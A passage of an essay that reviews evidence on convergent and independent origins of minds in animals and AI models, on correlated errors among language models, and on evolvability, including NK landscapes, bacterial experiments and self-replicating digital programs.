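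*Science* published three larger comparisons in February 2025. In one, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent positions in the circuit formed at different times and in different regions of the embryo, and their gene activity diverged early. The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved advanced sensory processing separately. In another, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. All three groups shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, but many excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, had diverged. Two regions of the chicken pallium began with different gene activity and became more alike late in development, so similar cells in an adult needn't have a similar origin.

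The third team, led by Nikolai Hecker, used neural networks to compare *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that control when a cell uses its genes. The inhibitory cells again matched well. The excitatory cells matched to varying degrees, and neurons from the mesopallium, a region of the bird pallium, most resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex. Zaremba's team found a similar resemblance. So some of the excitatory cells may share an ancestry even if the sensory circuits do not.

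Both explanations are therefore partly right. Birds and mammals inherited many of the same components, and apparently evolved similar circuits from some of them independently. This suggests that such circuits evolve easily from the brain of an early land vertebrate. It is weaker evidence about minds in general, because both lineages started from that brain.

### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm. It extended almost as it would in an intact animal, with a bend travelling towards the tip. The brain evidently doesn't have to specify every detail of the movement.

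That doesn't make each arm a separate mind. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues built a clear maze in which an octopus had to send one arm to a compartment where it could see food. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it couldn't follow a chemical trail. Most of the octopuses learned to guide the arm by sight, which requires the central brain. The brain and the arms share control, to a much greater degree than in people.

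Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, behave in some familiar ways despite this organisation. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues offered cuttlefish a choice between eating a piece of prawn at once and waiting for live shrimp, which they preferred. The cuttlefish waited for up to about two minutes, which is comparable to some large-brained vertebrates. If this result holds up, self-control of this sort doesn't require a vertebrate brain. Cephalopods are probably the best animal evidence that very different organisations can support complex learning, and so the best animal evidence for Kelly's claim that there are many kinds of mind.

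Even this origin was only partly independent. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. Unlike the octopus retina, the vertebrate retina faces backwards and has a blind spot where the nerve leaves. But both groups use versions of the gene *Pax6* to build their eyes. In 1995 Georg Halder and colleagues activated the mouse version in parts of a fruit fly's body that don't normally form eyes, and fly eyes grew there. The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably used the gene in a much simpler light-sensing organ. Likewise, both groups inherited neurons and many of their signalling chemicals before either had a large brain.

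### Colonies and slime moulds

An insect colony can make a decision that no member makes alone. When a honeybee swarm needs a home, scouts dance to advertise the sites they have found. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues showed that scouts also butt the dancers for rival sites, making those dancers more likely to stop. Support for each site builds up and suppresses support for the others until one wins. Models of decisions in the primate brain have the same structure, with groups of neurons in place of groups of bees, so the swarm and the brain perform similar computations with very different machinery.

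A colony can also have different weaknesses from its members. In 2011 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave rock ants a choice between two nests with different advantages, then added a third that was clearly worse than one of them. The poor option changed the preferences of single ants but not of whole colonies, possibly because few ants in a colony visit all the sites and compare them.

Whether a colony is a mind depends on how much a mind must be able to do besides deciding. Choosing a nest is a narrow ability, and resembling one circuit in a primate brain doesn't give a colony the other abilities. The slime mould is a harder case because the equation that Solé and colleagues use for its routes through a maze also describes a network of electrical resistors, in which the current divides so as to waste the least power. If finding an efficient route were enough for a mind, a network of resistors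 would have one. But slime moulds also use information about the past. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues showed that they avoid the slime they have left behind, which serves as a memory outside the body and helps them escape from a U-shaped trap. This is still far from a raven's profile of abilities.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

We can also compare artificial networks. A network converts each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*, which we can treat as a position in a space. Even if two networks use completely different numbers, we can check whether they place the same things close together.

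*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. The researchers' main measure can compare a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model places nearest. For its caption, they listed the ten others that the language model places nearest, then counted the matches between the two lists. Three matches out of ten give a score of 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

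More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which each event produces exactly one picture and one description. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, its ideal measure of similarity between observations *a* and *b* is

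log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

plus a constant. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments, and both occur in 0.5% of them, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001, or 50. They occur together 50 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. This number depends on the weather and not on whether the network learned from pictures or words, so both networks arrive at the same similarities.

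Huh and colleagues accept that the proof is limited because real captions leave out most of what a picture shows and pictures can't show everything a sentence can express. They expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks. They also acknowledge that researchers may be pushing AI towards human-like designs when other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### The re-tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is that wider networks, which use more numbers to represent each item, match better by chance. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

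They correct the scores by shuffling the captions so that these no longer match the pictures, and repeating the whole procedure many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.3 with a τ of 0.2 becomes 0.125. For a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, the correction lowered the correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the nearest-neighbour measure it left the correlation near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are neighbours, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

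Seven months later, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison had mixed up two differences, since the measures that survived were local and ignored exact distances, while those that weakened were global and used them. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all 1,024 items with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links two models share. Agreement on these links also rose with the models' ability after the correction. But when the models were required to agree closely on distances, the trend flattened at both the local and global scales. On this evidence, models increasingly agree on which items are related, but much less on how closely related they are.

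The most damaging re-test increased the number of pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the vision-language score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't eliminate agreement in general. Agreement between vision and language also held up when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of the total, so both kinds of model group cars together but place different cars closest to each other.

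Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing description doesn't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is defined as reasoning and knowledge. Their results fit the other two re-tests, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already about 1%. Only the agreement on broad categories held up in all three re-tests.

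Even that agreement has more than one possible source. The world may contain natural groups that any good learner will find, or the models may have learned human categories, since people chose the photographs, wrote the captions and put both on the same internet. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also objects that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that two models represent the same reality.

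### The same mistakes

Two students who make the same unusual mistake have probably copied or had the same teacher, while a shared right answer is weaker evidence of either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to two sets of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first set, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for which company made them.

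Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt anybody. The answer key can also be wrong. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test behind the second collection, contain errors. If a model is marked wrong on only a tenth of the questions, faulty questions could account for a large part of that tenth, and good models would agree on those because they were right. This might explain some of the extra agreement among accurate models.

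Shared errors make majority votes less reliable, whatever their cause. If fifteen judges each decided yes-or-no cases correctly 80% of the time, and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

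The result is similar for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of *r* leaves (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the error variance, which is 85% for these models. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2 only 47% would remain, but these human figures come from other research. Every forecaster errs in the same direction when something surprising happens, so the correlation depends on the questions, and a fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same ones.

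Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Pairs of different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most wrote that time is a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried the same request on 15 newer models, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers.

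Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much the similarity scores show, however. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as very similar. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the answers more varied by changing the prompt, which suggests that part of the sameness is default behavior rather than a limit on what the models can produce. Neither team collected responses from people, whose answers might also be alike. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike than people's.

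### What a clean independent origin would need

An ability has a clean independent origin in two lineages only if their common ancestor lacked both the ability and the specialised parts that make it easy to acquire, and neither lineage copied the other. Both must also have faced the same problem, since a difference between a mole's eye and a hawk's may only reflect what each animal needs to see.

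Birds and mammals meet the last two conditions reasonably well for planning and tool use, but they started with the same basic forebrain. Octopuses come closer to a separate origin, although they share older parts with us. No pair of well-known language models comes close. Their training text overlaps, their designers read the same papers, and some models learn from text that other models wrote. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. A vision model and a language model are more separate, but people made the data for both.

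This suggests a fairer experiment with artificial networks, in which researchers would build two simulated worlds with different regularities and no human text, then train several unlike architectures in each. If the architectures all developed the same organisation in one world and a different one in the other, the world would be determining the solution. If each architecture kept its own organisation in both worlds and still did well, there would be several workable designs. Researchers would also have to vary the starting points and training methods, because networks that all learn by small corrections might keep finding the same easily reached solution and miss others.

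## What makes a lineage able to keep improving

Natural selection can only keep better variants that arise some other way. In the late 1950s, Richard Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by altering their code at random and keeping the ones that worked best. He failed because almost any alteration scrambled what a program did. John Koza had much more success in the early 1990s by swapping whole branches between programs, each branch being a complete piece of calculation. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, used this contrast to argue that a lineage's ability to improve depends on how changes in its instructions affect what those instructions build.

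The instructions an organism inherits are its *genotype*, and the resulting body and behaviour are its *phenotype*. An engineer who evolves programs can choose how to write the genotype, and Wagner and Altenberg call this choice the *representation problem*. They compare it to getting a line of Shakespeare from monkeys. The chance is tiny either way, but it is much better with typewriters than with pencils, because a typewriter at least produces letters. A lineage is evolvable only if some of its mutations have a chance of being improvements, though mutations don't have to be directed towards improvement.

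*Variation* is the differences that exist in a population now, while *variability* is the population's tendency to produce differences. A population of identical bacteria has no variation but can still have great variability, just as sugar in a dry jar is still soluble. Two organisms with the same phenotype can also differ in the kinds of mutants they produce.

### Modularity

Many genes affect several traits at once, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. Suppose an animal has ten well-adjusted organs, and a mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of improving one of them. If the mutation affects only that organ, 1 mutation in 100 is an improvement. If it also disturbs the other nine, and each has a 50% chance of being unharmed, the proportion falls to 1 in 100 × 2⁹, or 1 in 51,200.

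In a *modular* organism, each gene mostly affects traits that serve the same function, so an improvement in one part rarely damages the others. In the fruit flies that grew extra eyes, for example, each eye kept its internal arrangement even in the wrong place. Birds' wings and legs share an underlying structure, but *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* points out that such limbs can evolve in different directions.

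Modularity helps a lineage improve later, but selection favors what works now, so the origin of modularity needs explaining. Wagner and Altenberg suggest that modularity can evolve when selection pushes one trait in a new direction and holds the others steady, because genes that separate that trait from the others then have an immediate advantage. In a simulation with 100 genes and a population of 200, mutations gradually came to have more effect on the trait under pressure and less on the steady one. This took about 4,000 generations, while the trait itself changed much faster.

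Modularity can also be a by-product of selection for fewer connections. Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel artificial retina. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, selection for performance alone produced networks that weren't modular and were slow to adapt to new environments, even though the problem could be divided in two. When the researchers also penalised connections, modular networks evolved. A network can therefore perform well but be organised in a way that makes it hard to improve.

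### Robustness and neutral change

A *robust* organism keeps the same phenotype when its genotype mutates. In *Robustness and evolvability* (2007), Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner who wrote with Altenberg) argued that robustness makes a single genotype less evolvable, since a mutation that doesn't change the phenotype can't improve it. He argued that this conflict doesn't exist for a phenotype, which many genotypes may share.

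His main example was RNA, a chain of chemical letters that folds into a shape. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that, for chains of 30 letters that use only G and C, about a tenth of the shapes account for over 93% of the sequences. Each of these sequences has 30 neighbours, one for each letter that could change. A fragile sequence might have 25 neighbours with new shapes, and a robust one only 10. But if a million connected sequences share the robust shape, a lineage can drift among them without losing it. The sequences it passes through have different neighbours, so in the long run the robust lineage can reach more new shapes.

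The same relationship holds for biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer, according to *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. So it isn't limited to RNA, but it may not be universal. *Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored* (2017) tested the argument on many random maps from genotype to phenotype and disputes that it solves the problem in general.

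Drifting also takes time, and a very robust population may die out before it finds anything new. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, modelled this and found that a population can adapt fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, provided that each genotype can reach only a few of the possible phenotypes. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) found in a laboratory test that more robust strains of the virus were better at evolving tolerance to heat. Robustness also helped in experiments with self-copying programs in a simple environment, but *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* leaves open whether it would help in a complex one.

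### The NK model

In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a model in which the amount of interaction between parts determines how rugged a fitness landscape is. It has two main settings, *N* and *K*, and works like this:

1. A design has *N* parts, each in state 0 or 1, so there are 2ᴺ possible designs.
2. Each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on the states of *K* other parts.
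3. For every combination of those *K* + 1 states, the contribution is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The fitness of a design is the average of its *N* contributions.
5. A climber changes one part at a time and keeps the change only if fitness rises.

Here is a small case with *N* = 2 and *K* = 1, so each part affects the other.

| Design | Contribution of part A | Contribution of part B | Fitness |
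|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 01 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A climber at 00 is stuck. Changing either part alone lowers its fitness, although changing both would raise it to 0.8.

When *K* is 0, the parts don't interact. Each part has one state that is best whatever states the others are in, so a climber can improve the parts in any order and always reach the only peak.

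When *K* is *N* − 1, every part affects every other. Changing one part replaces all the contributions with new random numbers, so neighbouring designs have unrelated fitnesses. A design is a local optimum if it is the best of a group of *N* + 1, made up of itself and its *N* neighbours. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1/(*N* + 1), and the expected number of local optima is

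2ᴺ/(*N* + 1)

This is 8/4, or 2, for three parts, and 1,024/11, or about 93, for ten. For 100 parts it is about 10²⁸.

The peaks also get lower as the number of parts grows, because an average of many random numbers is rarely far from 0.5. A typical peak has a fitness of about 0.64 with ten fully interacting parts, but only about 0.57 with 100. The single peak of a landscape without interactions averages 0.67, since each part can have the better of two random numbers. Interaction makes the climbs much shorter too. With 1,000 parts and no interaction, a climber makes about 500 improvements before it stops. With full interaction, it makes only about ten, because each improvement roughly halves the proportion of neighbours that are still better.

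Kelly pictures separate hills, each a whole type of mind. Hills that broad require moderate interaction between the parts of a design. If the parts don't interact, there is only one hill, and no lineage gets stuck partway up. If every part interacts with every other, there are many hills, but they are so small and jagged that similar designs perform no more alike than unrelated ones. In Kauffman's simulations with *K* at about 2, the highest peaks tended to be close together and to be where the most climbs ended, which is more hopeful than the landscape Kelly feared.

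The model also qualifies Kelly's claim that reaching higher ground depends on type rather than on sheer power. If a design has ten fully interacting parts and a climber can examine every alternative that differs in up to two of them, it compares 55 alternatives instead of 10, and the expected number of places where it can get stuck falls from 93 to 1,024/56, or about 18. If it can change up to three parts at once, the expected number falls to about 6. More search power therefore helps, but the number of alternatives to compare rises steeply. With 100 parts, a climber that changes up to three at once has to compare 166,750 alternatives, and the expected number of places to get stuck is still more than 10²⁴.

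Better organisation can do more than a wider search. Suppose the 100 parts form ten separate modules of ten, with full interaction inside each module and none between them. There are still about 5 × 10¹⁹ local optima, since each module has about 93 and they combine freely. But a typical local optimum now has a fitness of 0.64 instead of 0.57, because each module can reach a good arrangement without disrupting the others. This supports Kelly if such organisation counts as part of a mind's type. But nobody knows *N* or *K* for a mind, or whether a mind's abilities combine in anything like this way.

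### Ways around a peak

In the 1930s the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher objected that a drawing of hills is misleading because it has only two horizontal directions. A real genotype can change in thousands of ways, and a peak has to be a peak in all of them. Sergey Gavrilets developed a version of this argument in the 1990s. Suppose each design works or fails at random. If designs have *N* two-state parts and more than roughly 1/*N* of them work, each working design has more than one working neighbour on average, and many of them join into a huge network. With 1,000 parts, about one design in 1,000 has to work. A lineage can then travel a long way through the network without crossing a valley.

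On a completely random landscape, the extra directions don't keep a lineage that accepts only improvements from getting stuck. With 1,000 parts, only one design in 1,001 is a peak, but the lineage still reaches one in about ten steps because each step leaves fewer improvements available. The extra directions help more when a lineage can drift sideways, as robust ones do, or when similar designs have similar fitness.

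Measurements of real landscapes suggest that these conditions often hold. In 2023 Andrei Papkou and colleagues measured how well bacteria carrying different variants of one gene grew in the presence of an antibiotic. They tested more than 260,000 variants, covering nearly every combination of DNA letters at nine positions. They found 514 peaks, whereas a random landscape of the same size would have about 9,400. The comparison is rough, because most of the variants hardly worked. Many uphill paths led to the highest peaks. Andreas Wagner looked for mutations that make later mutations more beneficial. In *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation*, he reports finding more of them in data on a bacterial protein and a yeast RNA than in shuffled versions of the same data.

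A lineage can also gain new ways to vary. Cells sometimes make an extra copy of a gene by accident, and that copy can change while the original keeps doing its job. Altenberg proposed that the new genes most likely to survive are those that disturb existing functions least, so a genome that grows this way should become more modular. Lineages may therefore keep improving for a very long time. Michael Wiser and colleagues reported in 2013 that *E. coli* bacteria in a constant environment were still getting fitter after 50,000 generations. A curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off, although the gains shrank over time.

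### What can evolve in a feasible time

Counting peaks doesn't show how long a lineage takes to find one. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours can evolve without an impossibly large population or number of generations. In his theory, each circumstance an organism meets consists of *n* yes-or-no facts, and the organism responds with yes or no. Every circumstance has an ideal response. The organism's performance is the proportion of its responses that are ideal minus the proportion that are wrong, so an organism that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

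In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, which are tested in a limited number of circumstances. If some mutants are clearly better than the parent, one of them becomes the next parent. If none is, a mutant that does about as well as the parent takes over, so the theory includes neutral drift. A class of behaviours is *evolvable* if some system of mutation can, with high probability, reach a score of at least 1 − ε for any target in the class and from any starting point. The population, the number of tests and the number of generations may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of facts, and 1/ε, which is the usual definition of feasible in computer science. With 50 facts, *n*³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows too fast to be allowed, is more than a million billion.

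Valiant proved that rules requiring every condition on a list to be true, such as "respond if it is warm, wet and dark", are evolvable when all circumstances are equally common. Adding or dropping a condition usually changes a rule's score enough to affect selection.

*Parity* rules are not evolvable under the same conditions. A parity rule is to respond when an odd number of the facts on a list are true. Suppose the ideal list contains facts 1 and 2, and an organism uses facts 1 and 3. It is right in four of the eight possible circumstances and wrong in the other four, so its score is 0. Every other wrong list also scores 0, however many of its facts are wrong. Selection therefore can't favor lists that are closer to the ideal, and with 50 facts there are more than a million billion lists to try. The organism might use some other kind of rule on the way, but a theorem on learning that Michael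 Kearns published in 1993 shows that this wouldn't provide enough guidance either. Climbers in the NK model fail because there are too many peaks, whereas here they fail because the only peak is surrounded by flat ground.

A student who is shown the correct response to each circumstance can learn a parity rule easily. Each answer gives an equation about which facts are on the list, and with 50 possible facts, 50 suitable equations are enough to identify the list. Evolution works only from an overall score. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that, in an earlier version of Valiant's theory, a rule can evolve if and only if a restricted kind of learner can learn it. This learner can propose a rule and find out roughly how closely its responses match the ideal ones, but it is never shown an individual answer.

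Feldman's proof uses mutations that carry out the steps of a learning algorithm, and there is no reason to think that DNA mutates like this. His theorem therefore describes what evolution could achieve with the best representation, while Wagner and Altenberg asked how real organisms got a good one. The theorem also supports Turing's hope that an experimenter could be faster than natural selection, because someone who examines individual mistakes has information that no overall score contains. But Valiant's theory requires one system of mutation to work for every target in a class, so failing that test doesn't prove that a lineage could never evolve a particular behaviour it needs.

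### Selection for evolvability in bacteria

Experiments are needed to show whether evolvability determines which lineages survive, because theory can show only that evolvability might vary. These experiments show mechanisms that make a lineage more evolvable. They don't show which types of mind have those mechanisms, because none of the lineages evolved a mind. Showing that would require lineages of several types of mind.

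Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* in 1988 and regularly froze samples from them. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four bacteria from generation 500 of one population. Two carried mutations that later spread through the whole population, and the other two belonged to lineages that died out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

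To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let them evolve for 883 generations. The winners' first beneficial mutations raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more than the losers' did, which still left the winners about 4.5% behind. But by the end, their descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average than the losers' descendants. A less fit bacterium may gain faster just because it has more left to gain, but this would only explain why the winners caught up, not why they went ahead.

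The difference was in how mutations interacted, which is what *K* represents in the NK model. Mutations in a gene called *spoT* appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 populations and in none of the losers' 20. Adding one of these mutations greatly benefited a winner but had no significant effect on a loser. The losers had an earlier mutation in another gene, *topA*, that was useful by itself but cancelled most or all of the benefit of changing *spoT*. The winners had a different *topA* mutation, affecting the neighbouring amino acid in the same protein, that didn't cancel this benefit. This fits Kelly's suggestion that a less perfect mind may be more nimble, but the winners were evolvable because of their particular *topA* mutation, not because of their lower fitness.

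Draghi and Wagner (2008) argue that selection can favour evolvability if past environments are a good guide to future ones, which is an empirical question. They were replying to biologists who objected that selection has no foresight. Woods and colleagues found that a more evolvable lineage replaced a less evolvable one in the same flask, which is evidence against another objection, that only competition between whole populations could favour a higher rate of evolution.

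Barnett, Meister and Rainey went further in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025) by rewarding evolvability directly. They used four groups of eight lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can mutate between a form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, and a form that makes none. Each lineage had to evolve repeatedly from one form to the other and back, with six days for one change and three for the other. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, it went extinct and a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it.

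One group died out. In two others, lineages with a damaged DNA repair system took over, and their mutation rate was 300 to 350 times higher across the whole genome. This speeds up both useful and harmful mutations. Over 80 changes of form, the fourth group evolved a way to raise the mutation rate in one gene. Its successful lineages came to rely on a gene containing a seven-letter sequence that cells sometimes copied twice by mistake. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and switch it off. Removing them switches it on again, and so does adding two more copies, which makes 21 extra letters. Repeats also make further copying mistakes more likely. With six copies of the sequence, this kind of mutation was about 10,000 times as frequent in that gene as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere stayed normal. After the mechanism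 appeared, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per change of form.

This mechanism arose from 24 mutations in the gene, each of which had helped a cell to change form when it occurred. Together they made the gene about 30 times as active, and more active genes were more prone to copying mistakes. Barnett and colleagues then tested 32 lineages that had one extra copy of the gene under harder conditions, with a smaller population and only a day for each change. The lineages that survived had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16, so the mechanism could itself evolve.

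Unexpectedly, lineages that used the repeats picked up other mutations in 21% of the relevant changes, compared with 6% for lineages that changed by other routes. Some of these mutations improved growth, probably because a lineage that changed form early had more time left to adapt in other ways.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they enforced selection between lineages more strictly than nature usually does, although disease-causing bacteria that repeatedly face an immune system have similar mechanisms. The bacteria in the experiment also became good at returning to two forms that their ancestors had found. A lineage that has to produce ever greater minds would need an ability to solve new problems, and what these bacteria gained is closer to a memory of old ones.

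### Digital organisms

Biologists can follow many more generations in Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for running time. In 2003 Lenski and three colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. The programs earned extra running time by performing logical functions on numbers. The hardest function compared two numbers digit by digit and marked where they matched. The programs had only one basic logical operation and had to use it at least five times to perform this function.

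The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest one. The simpler functions provided parts that evolution could reuse, and their rewards kept those parts in the population. In one lineage the team traced in detail, the hardest function appeared after 111 mutations, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. At least one of the harmful mutations was necessary for the new function.

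*The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* reports that mutations are more likely to produce a new phenotype in organisms whose phenotypes are already complex, because these organisms contain more building blocks that mutations can alter or recombine. This is evidence against a general rule that success keeps a lineage from changing further. But researchers chose the rewards in Avida, and the steps from easy functions to hard ones were unusually well arranged. Valiant's parity rules have no such steps, and in his model they cannot evolve in a feasible number of generations.

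Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used digital organisms to study how a changing environment affects evolvability. Mutation rates rose, and lineages also evolved genotypes that a small change could switch from one useful phenotype to another. These genotypes helped them adapt quickly to environments they had met before, as the repeated sequence did for the bacteria. The higher mutation rates helped more in completely new environments. A lineage can therefore be highly evolvable towards familiar problems without being equally evolvable towards unfamiliar ones, so the two need separate measures.

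### Replicators from random code

Avida starts with a program that a person wrote to copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random code instead. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program in a simple language with ten instructions, and separated them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, so they changed without anyone scoring them. In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

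Replicators took over about as often in runs without random mutations. In runs of only 128 rounds, they took over in 3 of 1,000, compared with 22% when one handwritten replicator was planted. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, rather than through luck in the starting code or random mutation.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, has since changed this interpretation. The original study could detect replicators only after they had taken over. The new team built a test that recognises a single replicator by running it against random strings and checking that its copies still work after five rounds. They then counted how many programs each method had to test, on average, before one copied itself.

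| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs in a soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all characters equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half of the characters instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful character made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction beat plain random sampling at finding self-copying programs, but random sampling with a better mix of characters easily beat interaction. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search in another language. But Knierim and colleagues found that a replicator needs interaction to spread. When they blocked programs from building up longer pieces of copied code, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

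The choice of language mattered even more than the mix of characters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language that has only one instruction but can express any computation. No replicators appeared after billions of program runs, although handwritten ones spread quickly. The shortest replicator the team could write was 60 characters long, but none appeared in a variant that allowed one of 25 characters either. Two languages that can express the same computations can therefore differ greatly in what random changes to their programs are likely to produce.

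These soups are weaker evidence about how a lineage keeps improving than about how its first replicator arises. Living things speed up their evolution by recombining genes from different individuals, but Knierim and colleagues no longer consider the interaction of programs in the soup a good model of this. How to reproduce the benefits of recombination in such a system is still an open problem.

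## Whether a system can design something better than itself

People have long felt that a maker must exceed what it makes. Descartes argued in 1641 that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Four decades later, in a letter quoted in *Animals and Machines*, the writer Bernard de Fontenelle wrote that a male and a female dog will eventually produce a third dog, but two watches never produce another watch. If a watch can't make even its equal, a machine that makes something better than itself seems impossible.

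### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann answered this intuition in lectures he gave in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He began with two opposite conclusions about complexity, by which he meant, roughly, the difficulty of what a machine can do. Both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a complete description of the new machine and rules for building it, so complexity ought to fall at every step. But living things produce offspring as complex as themselves, and today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

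He imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. Some process signals, some are rigid girders, some contract like muscles, and others weld or cut. A chain of girders serves as a tape, with a side piece at a joint for a 1 and no side piece for a 0, and the tape can hold a description of any machine.

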